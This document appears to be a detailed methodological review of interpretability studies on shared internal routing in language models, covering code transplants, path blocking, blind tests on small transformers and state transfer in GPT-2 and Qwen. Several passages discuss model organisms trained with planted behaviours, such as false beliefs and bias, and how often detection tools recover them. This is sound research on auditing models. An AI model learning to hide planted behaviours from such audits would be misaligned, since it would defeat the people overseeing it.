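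Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an outside encoder can compress a distributed representation into a single code even when the network reads the parts separately. They follow the comparison with interventions on the frozen model and a blind test on small transformers with known routing. *Latent Assembly* (2026), a later study of operations that recur across tasks, includes intervention in its definition of an operation. A proposed operation must predict the result both on ordinary runs and when researchers install new internal states in new contexts. These states can include combinations that no prompt produces, such as Network B's $(7, 4)$.

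## Transplanting the recovered code and blocking its paths

A short code can predict a model's answers even if the model doesn't use that code. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. An outside encoder could use the neuron to predict whether "he" or "she" comes next, even though the model gets its information about gender from somewhere else.

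Ma and colleagues therefore separate three questions about the code that their encoder extracts from a hidden state: whether it is sufficient to predict the answers to later operations, whether a researcher can control those answers by changing it, and whether the model uses it when nobody intervenes. Comparing description lengths tests only sufficiency. They tested control by transplanting codes between prompts, and tested whether the model uses the code on its own by blocking paths inside the model.

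### Inserting a donor's code

In each trial, Ma and colleagues replace the base prompt's code with the donor's at the same layer and position, and leave the rest of the base's hidden state unchanged. In the main condition, the two prompts match in task family, difficulty, output length and the size of the code. Suppose the base describes objects A, B and C in a row, and the donor describes a different arrangement of D, E and F. If the transplant succeeds, the model answers the target question according to the donor's arrangement, but it still uses the base's names and answers other questions as before.

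*Target correctness* is the fraction of trials in which the model gives the answer implied by the donor's relation or value. *Locality* is the fraction of other items, chosen in advance, that keep their base values. *Copy preservation* is one minus the rate at which unneeded donor content, such as a name, appears in the answer. The composite is the average of the three.

| Measure | Shared | Local | Mixture | Distributed |
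|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target correctness | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Locality | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Copy preservation | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Composite | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Shared leads on every measure. The composites are all about a point lower than the averages of the printed scores. Ma and colleagues attribute this to rounding, but rounding to two decimal places can't produce a gap that large. The supplement also gives much lower failure rates for the recovered code than the table implies, with about 4% errors on non-target items instead of 12%, and about 3% donor copying instead of 15%.

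The high locality is puzzling for a code that is supposed to serve every operation. It has to record every register that any operation reads, so replacing the whole code should change all the registers. Locality could still be high if the researchers replaced only some entries of the code, or if the donor and base agreed on the other registers. The published description doesn't specify whether either was the case.

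The composite's scale is also misleading. A transplant that did nothing would score about 0.67, the average of perfect locality, perfect copy preservation and almost no target correctness. Mixture and Distributed score below that, so target correctness is the more informative column.

### Donors from other families

Ma and colleagues repeated the test with donors from a different task family, and with *matched-random* donors, which keep the size and position of the inserted code but not its causal role. These are the composite scores:

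| Donor | Shared | Local | Mixture | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Different family | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Random, matched | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The same-family scores are well above the random ones, so disturbing that layer by a similar amount doesn't alone explain the result. The cross-family result is harder to interpret because the supplement calls the transfer "near random", but Shared's cross-family score of 0.78 is about 70% of the way from the random score to the same-family score.

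The composite score may explain part of the conflict. Ma and colleagues report that cross-family transplants often preserve the base's context and output format without producing the donor's answer, and such transplants would still have a fairly high composite score. But even with perfect locality and copy preservation, a composite of 0.78 requires a target correctness of about 0.34. The tables don't break down the cross-family and random scores, so readers can't check whether their target correctness was similar.

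### The scores rank codes, not routes

The researchers built all four codes and put them into the same frozen language model. The scores therefore compare the codes and do not by themselves show how the model routes information.

Network B, the small network from the first section, shows why. Its two operations read separate copies of a number. These copies always agree on natural inputs, so a reconstructor trained on those inputs learns to write the same value to both. Inserting the Shared code then has the same effect as copying the whole layer, so the code gets a perfect score even though the network has no shared interface.

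Local's lower scores are some evidence against private channels, since a good set of operation-specific codes should work well if the model has such channels. But each of Local's channels may have been narrower than Shared's or trained on less data, and either could make its transplants worse.

A better test would insert one code and then try several operations. Ma and colleagues describe such a measure, called operation consistency, but they report no value for it in their results tables. The closest published result comes from pairing each role of the donor's code with each role of the later operation, for three roles called map, compose and reduce. Transplants succeeded 81% to 88% of the time when the roles matched, and mostly between 0% and 6% when they did not.

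They interpret this as evidence that the code is selective. But the result fits poorly with a shared interface, because a state that serves several operations should work whichever one comes next. Separate channels would produce the same grid. The result is less of a problem if the roles refer to different pieces of information in the prompt, since a code for one piece shouldn't provide the answer to a question about another.

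### The mediated fraction

To study natural use, Ma and colleagues looked for paths from "producer" sites in the middle layers, where the state forms, to "consumer" sites in later layers. They blocked one path at a time and computed its mediated fraction from the effect on the answer before and after:

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{blocked}}}{\Delta_{\text{total}}}$$

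The average was 0.749 across 25 proposed paths and 0.150 across 25 null paths. The null paths matched the proposed ones in length, rank, activation size and how easily an intervention there changes the output, so those properties do not explain the difference.

How the researchers chose the paths might explain some of it. They kept a path if blocking it reduced the effect and restoring the code brought the effect back. Paths that pass this filter will tend to have a higher mediated fraction than unfiltered paths. Ma and colleagues fixed the threshold on validation data, but they do not state whether they chose the paths and measured the fractions on separate examples.

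Two related tests gave similar gaps. One checked whether the correct code could restore behaviour through the same components whose removal had damaged it (0.683, against 0.121 for null paths). The other blocked routes that feed several operations (0.714 against 0.138). The second test is the most relevant to sharing because it covers several operations at once, but the blocked route could still be a common source that later splits into separate copies.

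### Spare routes

A network may use a path even when the path's mediated fraction is low. For example, suppose a network keeps two copies of a number and outputs the larger one. Both copies are 4 in the base run, and a researcher changes their shared source so that both become 7, which raises the output from 4 to 7. Blocking the path to the first copy holds that copy at 4, but the second copy is still 7, so the output is too. The mediated fraction is therefore 0 when either path is blocked alone and 1 when both are blocked.

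The mediated fractions change if the researcher lowers the number from 7 to 4, even though the wiring is the same. Blocking either path alone keeps one copy at 7, so the output stays at 7 and each path has a mediated fraction of 1. Mediated fractions are therefore not shares of a total, and the figure of 0.749 does not mean that a proposed path carries three-quarters of the information.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a spare route can compensate for a blocked one and lower the figure. Their setup has many possible spare routes, because the words that name the operation come after the prefix, and the model can attend to every prefix position while processing them, not only the one whose state the researchers saved. Shared's target correctness of 0.91 suggests that the other positions rarely override an inserted code, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on them when nobody intervenes.

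Blocking several routes together would help, because the base run, the unblocked run and five single blocks cover only seven of the 32 combinations of open and blocked routes that five parallel routes allow. But blocking many routes at once can damage the model in general, so Ma and colleagues recommend comparing it with equally large blocks elsewhere.

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) analyse a related problem. Suppose attention head A feeds head B. Changing A makes B recompute its output, while changing B leaves A at its original value. Neither experiment creates a state in which A has changed and B holds something other than its natural response, so these experiments cannot detect an interaction that matters only in such states.

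When the connection from A to B is linear, changing one head at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions in the space of explanations that are cubic polynomials in the two heads' outputs. With five sites, the figure is 71.4%. Changing both heads together can reveal the missing interactions.

The interactions may still be small. In a well-studied GPT-2 Small circuit, Kadu and colleagues found that changing an upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. Single-head measurements carried over well in that circuit, but they needed the joint intervention to learn this.

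### A tie with J-space

Many subspaces of a hidden state can influence a model's answers, so Ma and colleagues compared their recovered code with several alternatives. The strongest alternative was J-space, an earlier candidate for a reusable subspace. The transplantation scores, read from their plots, were roughly 82 for J-space, 80 for the recovered code, 62 for features from sparse autoencoders and similar networks, 54 for a direction based on the output gradient, and 41 for a random subspace.

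They conclude that J-space and the recovered code are equivalent in practice. They cite a TOST, which tests whether a difference is smaller than a margin set in advance, and describe its result as non-significant. However, a TOST supports equivalence only when its result is significant. The similar scores show no advantage for the recovered code in this test, but they don't establish that the two subspaces are the same.

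Most of the code may also be unnecessary. Only 7 of its 64 entries had an effect that survived correction for multiple testing.

### The dormant-pathway objection

A transplant can succeed through a route that the model normally leaves inactive. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 with the three-unit network from the first section, which stores $x$ as $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. Transplanting along the misleading direction, which combines the first two units, produces the donor's answer by activating the second unit, which is normally zero.

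They argued that such directions should be common in MLP layers. The layer they studied in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 internal units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal state have no effect on its output. Using their direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part that the output weights ignore. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

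Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion", arguing that these are ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues had presented as the genuine carrier. Removing the part that the output weights ignore left the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a transplant along it had only 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore reject the genuine direction as well.

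That result depends on the length of the vector. The transplantation formula that Makelov and colleagues use requires a vector of length 1. When the remaining vector is rescaled to that length, a base of 4 and a donor of 7 give the state $(4, 1.2, 4.6)$ and an output of 7, which is the full effect. The genuine direction therefore passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expect the rescaling to strengthen their objection. The misleading direction also passes, because the removal leaves the same vector, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

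Their criticisms of the language-model experiments are stronger. The 46.7% reduction switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A proportional reduction can be large even when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is still important.

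Wu and colleagues also objected to a second experiment, on factual recall, which fitted a new direction to each pair of facts. A direction fitted to a single pair may only return the donor's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

The deeper disagreement is about which parts of a network count as real units. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of the genuine one. To decide which description is right, they rely on the boundaries between a transformer's components, such as attention heads and MLP layers.

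### How far blocking and restoration answer it

The rotation also creates a problem for blocking. The table shows four interventions on the toy network, first along the misleading direction and then along the third unit. The base stores 4 and the donor stores 7.

| Intervention | Output, misleading direction | Output, third unit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the donor's value into the base run | 7 | 7 |
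| Run the donor, but hold the direction at its base value | 4 | 4 |
| Set the direction to zero in the base run | 0 | 0 |
| Then restore its base value | 4 | 4 |

The second row shows a blocking test. The donor's input would normally raise the output from 4 to 7. Blocking either direction removes the whole effect, so both have a mediated fraction of 1. Ablation and restoration, in the last two rows, do not distinguish the two directions either.

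Blocking the network's actual connections does separate them. When the input goes from 4 to 7, cutting the connection from the second unit changes nothing, while holding the third unit's connection at its base value removes the entire effect. Blocking therefore answers the objection only if it acts on connections between the model's own components. If Ma and colleagues blocked only the part of each path that lies within the code's subspace, their test would have the same weakness as the transplant. They describe the paths by layers, positions and channels of the recovered interface, which does not establish which kind of blocking they used.

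The matched null paths don't resolve this question either. They show that an arbitrary path with similar properties has less effect, but nobody trained those paths to influence the answer. A fairer control would fit a code in the same way to a site the model is known not to use.

The training objective is one of two reasons to think the problem is smaller here than in the MLP experiments. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that directions trained to make the donor's answer as likely as possible often have a larger effect than copying the whole state, and that training them to match the whole state's effect removes most of the excess. Ma and colleagues trained their codes to reproduce the model's own answer distributions, which is closer to the second approach. However, their transplantation tables don't include a whole-state transplant, so readers can't check for an excess.

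The other reason is that the codes come from the residual stream. Every earlier component that affects a token position has to write to the stream there, so a signal at that position cannot bypass the state as it can bypass an MLP layer. But this does not rule out every misleading code. Sutter and colleagues point out that a method can link a direction that distinguishes inputs to a different direction that steers outputs. Both can be active in ordinary use even though the model never connects them. For example, the method could make the gender of a subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. They found such links in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. An encoder and a reconstructor could also create such a link, since nothing requires the reconstructor to write where the encoder reads.

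Makelov and colleagues checked for this when they found a direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream that they considered genuine. Its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% when they removed the part that the relevant later heads ignore. The direction was also close to the one those heads were most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The earlier heads known to supply the information also wrote to this direction. A similar comparison for each operation would show whether the later components that perform "double" and "add three" read the same part of the state as Ma and colleagues' encoder.

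## A blind test on sixteen small transformers with known routing

Nobody knows how Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3-8B routes information between operations, so results on those models cannot show whether a "Shared" verdict is correct. Ma and colleagues therefore ran their procedure on 16 *model organisms*, small models trained to have a known internal organisation. The procedure identified the organisation correctly in 14 of them. The two models it got wrong both had local channels, and it labelled one of the two Shared.

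### What the procedure received

The small transformers have six layers, a hidden state of 256 entries and a vocabulary of 512 tokens. If their layers have the usual proportions, each has about 5 million weights, roughly 300 times fewer than Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ma and colleagues trained them for 3,000 steps, using five random seeds for each organisation, and kept four models per organisation for the test.

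Every organism has "producers" that supply information and "consumers" that use it. Ma and colleagues built the routes between them to follow one of the four organisations. A Local organism, for example, gives each route its own workspace.

The procedure received each organism's activations and future signatures, but not its label. It then chose among the four candidate codes using the same scoring rule as for the language models. The test was blind, but every organism had one of the four designs on the list, and a pretrained model may match none of them.

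### Both errors were on Local models

| True organisation | Labelled Shared | Labelled Local | Labelled Mixture | Labelled Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Distributed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Random guessing would get 14 or more right about once in four million tries. The procedure labeled only 5 of the 16 models "Shared", so it doesn't give every model that label. The paths it recovered had an average overlap of 0.87 with the true ones.

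Ma and colleagues suggest that the Local errors came from routing that was weakly separated or partly shared. This is plausible because training can still fill each route's separate workspace with the same content. Such a model would resemble Network B, whose two operations read separate copies of one number, and a single code would predict its answers well. But Ma and colleagues don't specify in the published description whether the workspaces hold copies of the same information. If each one holds something different, the Local organisms are an easier case than Network B, and the test provides little evidence about how the procedure handles duplicate copies.

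The correct organisation beat the runner-up by an average of 0.183 nats, with a reported spread of 0.047. If that spread is a standard deviation, the average must exclude the two mislabelled models, because their margins are negative and 16 values with this mean and spread could not include two negative ones.

The missing margins would help in judging the Qwen and Llama results. The Local organism mislabeled Shared must have had a positive Sharedness Gain despite having no shared interface. If its gain was 0.01 nats, the gains of 0.216 on Qwen and 0.294 on Llama would look fairly safe, but if it was 0.2, the Qwen result would be about the same size as a known false positive. The comparison would still be rough, because the organisms have a much smaller vocabulary and different tasks.

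### One error in twelve

The *false-Shared rate* is the fraction of models without a shared interface that a test wrongly labels as having one. Here it was 1 in 12 (8.3%). Ma and colleagues had set a target below 5% and mark the criterion as only partly met.

With 12 models, only a perfect score could have met the target. A procedure with a true error rate of 5% would make at least one error 46% of the time. One with a true error rate of 10% would still get a perfect score 28% of the time. So missing the target is weak evidence that the true error rate is above 5%, and a perfect score would have been weak evidence that it was below.

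The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.2% to 38%. If the rate were at the lower end, a test of 12 models would produce one or more errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, the test would produce at most one error only 2.5% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same interval to the rate of harmful outputs.

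The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, gives an interval from −7% to 24%, although a rate cannot be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such intervals are unreliable for small samples and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval here is 1.5% to 35%, which is not much narrower than the exact one.

Showing that the rate is below 5% would take many more models. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of testing $n$ models without an error would be $0.95^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

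$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The researchers would therefore need to test 59 models without a shared interface and make no errors. Quality Digest gives the same number for showing that a manufacturing process is at least 95% reliable. If they allowed one error, they would need 93 models. A perfect score on 12 models would only have shown that the error rate was below about 22%.

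These calculations treat the models as independent samples. If the four models of each kind differ only in their random seed, they are repeats of one design. More seeds would then give a precise error rate for that design, but not for other ways of building a model with local channels.

The false-Shared rate of 8.3% also depends on the mix of models. The procedure labelled one of the four Local organisms as Shared, but none of the eight Mixture and Distributed ones. If the same error rates held for a set of ten Local organisms, one Mixture and one Distributed, the expected false-Shared rate would be 21%.

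### How far a "Shared" verdict favours Shared over Local

Local was the closest competitor to Shared on both language models, so the most important error to check for is labelling a Local model Shared. The procedure gave the label Shared to all four Shared transformers and to one of the four Local ones. At these rates, a Shared model is four times as likely as a Local one to get that label.

A researcher who had considered Shared and Local equally likely should then be 80% confident in Shared. One who had considered Local four times as likely as Shared should think the odds are even.

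The ratio is very uncertain because it comes from four models on each side. The exact 95% interval for the rate at which the procedure labels Shared models Shared is 40% to 100%, and for Local models it is 0.6% to 81%. In the extreme case where the true rates were 40% and 81%, a "Shared" verdict would favour Local by about two to one. Even the direction of the difference is not well established, since a procedure that gave the label to five of these eight models at random would include all four Shared ones 1 time in 14.

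Ma and colleagues write that even a small systematic false-Shared rate would require changing the scoring rule, candidates or thresholds before interpreting results on real models. But they kept the procedure and narrowed their claim, describing Shared as the best of the tested alternatives. One error among four Local models is too little evidence to tell whether the problem is systematic. Testing 20 more Local models would help, because a procedure with a true error rate of 25% would have a more than 99% chance of mislabeling at least one.

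### Why the error rate may not carry over to pretrained models

Even a precise error rate for the organisms might not apply to Qwen or Llama. Ma and colleagues designed the organisms' routes, but a pretrained model develops its own, which may be redundant or overlap with unrelated computations. The organisms also have much narrower hidden states. If their codes had 64 entries, as in the language models, each code would be 25% as wide as the hidden state, compared with about 4% on Qwen and 1.6% on Llama.

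Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often a different interpretability method fails on built and pretrained models. They studied *circuits*, subsets of a model's components and connections that may carry out a particular task. A common score rates a circuit by how closely its output matches the full model's when researchers replace the signals from outside the circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and counted how often the better-scoring circuit reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts.

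The score chose the worse circuit in 18.0% of pairs from pretrained models. On ten models from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of small transformers trained to have known circuits, it did so in 8.7% of pairs. Measuring the error rate only on the InterpBench models would therefore have underestimated the rate on pretrained models by about half.

Geng and colleagues point out that the two groups differ in their tasks, models and candidate circuits, so this result does not show that error rates generally double. They also count tied pairs in the total, and ties may have been more common on the built models, where many circuits matched the model perfectly. For circuits from one of the four search methods, the error rate was higher on the built models, at 16.2% against 13.2%.

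The way researchers train an organism can also change what a tool finds. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) use "organism" more broadly, to mean a language model trained to show a planted behaviour, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They trained 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods. For each behaviour, they adjusted the training so that different versions showed it about equally often.

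They then tried to identify the behaviours with four tools for reading internal states. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time for the directly trained organisms, but only 16.3% of the time for "students", new models that had learned the behaviour from an organism's outputs. Among students, the rate was 28.9% when the organism had been trained on example conversations and 5.6% when it had been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. No ranking of the training methods held across all the behaviours, tools and base models.

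Szablewski and colleagues looked for planted behaviours, so their results apply to routing only by analogy, but they suggest that random seeds are the wrong thing to vary. Shuffling the order of the training data for one behaviour barely changed the results, while changing the training method often made a large difference. Ma and colleagues report several seeds for each organisation, but only one training setup.

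Organisms may be easier to interpret than pretrained models, and the true error rate would then be higher than the measured one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this view, since it found clear traces of the planted training in 33 organisms and judged those traces artificially strong. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that plants decision rules in language models, concludes that a method that struggles in such a favourable setting is unlikely to work in a harder one. By this reasoning, the one false-Shared error matters more than the 14 successes.

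But model organisms can also be harder to interpret. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the organisms from the Lottery study with the logit lens, a tool that translates a hidden state into words. The lens revealed more of the planted behaviour in organisms that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Training that damages a model may therefore also hide the behaviour.

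The pattern was not consistent in a second set of organisms, which Wang and colleagues trained to make biased medical decisions. With a related tool, planted racial bias was easier to see in more capable models, but planted gender bias was harder to see in models with better chat quality. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to assume that an error rate measured on organisms is always too low.

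### A harder set of organisms

Ma and colleagues propose using models that vary the amount of shared traffic continuously, instead of four pure types. Plotting the procedure's accuracy against the amount of sharing would show where it stops working. The procedure could then label close cases "ambiguous". With 59 models at each of 11 levels of sharing, the test would need 649 models. This is plausible because the models are small, though the procedure would have to fit all four candidates to each one.

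Graded sharing would also require a clearer definition of an error. If eight operations read one state and two others have private copies, whether "Shared" is the wrong label depends on a cutoff. The false-Shared rate would be meaningful only if researchers chose that cutoff before the test.

Their proposal also includes redundant routes, which would show how often spare paths mislead the blocking tests. It includes nonlinear gates as well, which could send "compare" through the shared state for small numbers and through a private channel for large ones. A researcher who tested only small numbers would find a shared interface and miss the private channel. Other organisms would mix the interface with an unrelated training goal or change their routing on unfamiliar data.

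The Lottery results suggest varying the training method as well. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including students that learn from another organism's outputs, but a student can learn to give the same answers with different wiring. The student of a Local teacher might therefore develop a shared interface, and the researchers would no longer know its correct label. They could avoid this by building the routing into the student's architecture, or by changing only the training data and objective.

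The organisms could also process ordinary language. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each active neuron's exact contribution is known, so researchers can check whether an interpretability tool recovers it. The design doesn't fix which operations share a state, but a similar model with built-in routes could test the procedure on natural text where the correct answer is still known.

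## Moving one internal state between prompts in GPT-2 and Qwen

Ma and colleagues fitted a code before transplanting it, and the fitting could have produced some of the effect. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, copied a state into a fixed site in the network without further training. In GPT-2, the copied state worked almost as well as the prompt it came from. They also found that training could produce the same behaviour at several other positions, so a trained intervention can succeed at a position the model wasn't already using. But the state they moved specifies which operation to perform, rather than information that several operations use.

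### Choosing the site on one set of examples

In the main task, GPT-2 receives a short prompt with a control token that determines whether it should add, subtract or copy. Lu and colleagues call this *routing* and score how often the model takes the right route.

GPT-2 medium, which the researchers used for most of their searches, has 24 layers. With four token positions and three kinds of output (attention, MLP or the whole layer), that gives 288 possible sites for an intervention. The *support/query lock* guards against picking a site that worked only by chance. The researchers search for the layer, position and attention heads on "support" examples, freeze their choice, and run it once on "query" examples. Any redesign after that counts as a new experiment. In a small toy model, choosing on support data did almost as well as choosing on the query data itself, with a difference of at most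 0.007.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) also uses training data to lock its choice of site, in this case the site where a model decides whether to ask a question or act. In four of five model families, the locked site matched the one found by an exploratory search on test data. In the fifth, OLMo-3, the effect was spread across layers 17 to 21, and the procedure picked layer 21. Locking the choice makes the site's score fair, but it doesn't show that the site is unique.

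It also leaves the researchers to choose which kinds of site and intervention to search. In an appendix experiment on a different task, Lu and colleagues had 8,896 candidate rules left after selection, and these scored from 23 to 31 out of 32 on outside data.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) used a stricter procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It fixed a list of 36 candidates in advance and corrected for the size of the list. Five candidates passed on the first set of data and three on the second, but only one passed on both.

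### The controls

Lu and colleagues ran necessity and sufficiency tests on the two quantities that attention reads from each position. To test *necessity*, they removed what the transferred state contributes and checked whether accuracy fell. To test *sufficiency*, they added that contribution to a run that lacked it and checked whether accuracy rose.

When a model processes a token, each attention head compares a *query* from that token with a *key* from each position it can attend to, then reads *values* mostly from the positions whose keys match the query. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that where a head reads from is separable from what it reads there. Replacing the keys at the control position therefore changes how much later tokens attend to it, while replacing the values changes what they receive from it.

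The *wrong-site* control writes the state at another layer or position. If that worked equally well, the chosen site would have no special role.

A transplant might also succeed because the inserted numbers have the right general statistics, whatever they encode. The *moment-matched* control tests this by mixing the states from several examples while preserving their mean and covariance. Suppose one entry of the state is 0, 0 and 3 in three examples. A suitable mixture turns these into −1, 2 and 2, which have the same mean (1) and variance (2), although no example keeps its own value. If the behaviour persists, it didn't depend on each example having its own state. But if all three examples call for addition, anything their states have in common stays in the mean, so the mixed states could still select addition.

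### Adding, subtracting and copying

The donor in the three-operation task is a control embedding, a list of numbers that Lu and colleagues optimised to make GPT-2 take the right route. The receiver lacks this signal and performs at chance. They wrote the donor's state into the receiver at the control position in the first layer's output. For comparison, they used a weaker patch that they call "centered" but do not describe in detail.

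| Condition | Routing accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver | 0.333 |
| Donor | 0.824 |
| Transferred state | 0.799 |
| Centred patch | 0.541 |
| Transferred state, keys from the centred patch | 0.723 |
| Transferred state, values from the centred patch | 0.611 |
| Transferred state, both from the centred patch | 0.541 |
| Centred patch, both from the transferred state | 0.799 |

The transferred state recovers 95% of the donor's advantage over chance, and so does a one-dimensional version. Replacing the values lowers performance by 0.188 and replacing the keys lowers it by 0.076, so most of the difference between the two patches lies in what later tokens receive from the control position.

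Lu and colleagues describe the last two rows as exact necessity and exact sufficiency. The control position affects later tokens only through its keys and values. If the replacement covers every layer above the patch, swapping both must therefore reproduce the other run's results at later tokens. The exact match would then confirm that the software works, and it would occur for a patch at any single position. The necessity test also returns accuracy to 0.541, not to the chance level of 0.333. Almost half of the improvement over chance remains because the centred patch also carries some of the routing signal.

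The wrong-layer results are partly guaranteed as well. Accuracy falls steadily with depth and reaches chance at layer 23. That is the last layer of GPT-2 medium, counting from zero, so no attention remains to carry the state to another token. Success at the first layer is also unsurprising if the donor and receiver prompts differ only in the control token. The two runs then start out different only at that position, so inserting the donor's state there early, before attention has moved much information from it to other tokens, should reproduce most of the donor's behaviour.

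The tests on attention heads are more informative. Ablating 12 heads chosen on support data lowered accuracy by 0.040, compared with an average of 0.004 for 60 random sets from the same layers, none of which lowered it by more than 0.015. The 12 heads help carry the signal, but most of the behaviour remains without them. Retaining an accuracy of 0.757 required the top 40 heads.

### Training can rebuild the behaviour elsewhere

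The second task has only two operations, addition and subtraction, so chance accuracy is 0.5. The donor scored 0.942, and transferring its state to the control position at layer 1 gave 0.911. Lu and colleagues then tested whether training could reach the same accuracy from other positions. They left the control token random and trained an embedding at one other *prompt slot*, a position in the prompt whose embedding the optimiser may change. The slots a, b and eq are apparently the two operands and the equals sign.

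| Method | Accuracy | Smallest training cost to match the transfer (examples × steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred state | 0.911 | 0 |
| Trained control slot | 0.959 | 3,200 |
| Trained slot a | 0.952 | 6,400 |
| Trained slot b | 0.955 | 3,200 |
| Trained slot eq | 0.948 | 25,600 |

All four trained slots beat the transferred state. Training a slot shows that the rest of the network can respond to a suitable signal from that position, but not that such a signal was there before. Slot b's 0.955 therefore does not establish that GPT-2 normally keeps its routing signal there, since the same reasoning would place the signal at every position tested.

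Relearning was harder with only four pairs of support examples, where the other slots stayed well below the control slot even after longer training. On the three-operation task, they reached only 0.68 to 0.71 with the same 800 training steps, compared with 0.798 for the transfer. Training a small update to the weights of one early attention module, with the embeddings fixed, left accuracy at chance on both tasks.

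The zero in the table does not count the training that Lu and colleagues had already done on the donor's control embedding. That training may also explain why the control position is special, since they put the signal there. Training a donor at slot b might well have produced a transferable state at that slot, but they do not report that test. The result is evidence that GPT-2 can reuse a state the donor prompt already contains, but it does not show that GPT-2 developed a routing interface at the control position on its own.

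Copying one internal state between prompts can fail when a prompt conveys the task through several worked examples. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared prompts containing ten correct examples of a task with prompts whose answers had been shuffled. Copying the final token's state from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at a single layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and every later one. Later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples, which remained in the prompt.

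### Copying tasks need a wider interface

Moving the state at a single site was no longer enough when GPT-2 had to generate a sequence. On a two-token copying task, the fully patched run had a token accuracy of 0.855. Moving only keys and values into the baseline run gave 0.727, and adding the queries raised this to 0.817. With ten tokens, the corresponding scores were 0.700, 0.504 and 0.650. Accuracy fell sharply when transfers were restricted to the first token.

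These numbers are hard to judge because the comparison omits the accuracy of the baseline run. On a related task, copy12, pushing the model along random directions gave a token accuracy of about 0.69, so a score of 0.650 may not be far above what a poor intervention achieves. A ten-token test provides better evidence, because swapping states between neighbouring examples destroyed the effect. The swap preserves the overall statistics, so the transfer must depend on which example a state belongs to.

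Success with a wider interface is also weaker evidence that the operations share it, just as copying the whole layer could not distinguish Network B from a network with a shared interface.

### On Qwen, random states sometimes work too

The Qwen routing experiments use operator words, such as "plus" and "minus". At first the results look even cleaner than GPT-2's. Inserting the donor's state at the operator token raised routing accuracy from 0 to 1, and the reverse swap lowered it from 1 to 0. Replacing only the values was enough, while replacing only the keys had no effect. Accuracy was 0.188 with random keys and values, and 0.383 with an intervention at the last prompt token.

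Stricter versions of the experiment gave less clear results. When Lu and colleagues kept the receiver's prompt fixed, random keys and values scored 0.863. Over a series of harder rewordings, the score for random keys and values fell from 0.852 to 0.488, while the correct ones continued to score 1. Shuffling the donors made no clear difference, and the model showed almost no preference for a particular donor's answer.

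Lu and colleagues therefore treat the role of donor identity as unresolved. If the shuffling stayed within one operation, a pure operation signal would produce this result, since any addition prompt should work as well as any other. The high random scores are a bigger problem, because either the random states retained some of the operation signal or a roughly suitable disturbance was enough to make the receiver switch routes.

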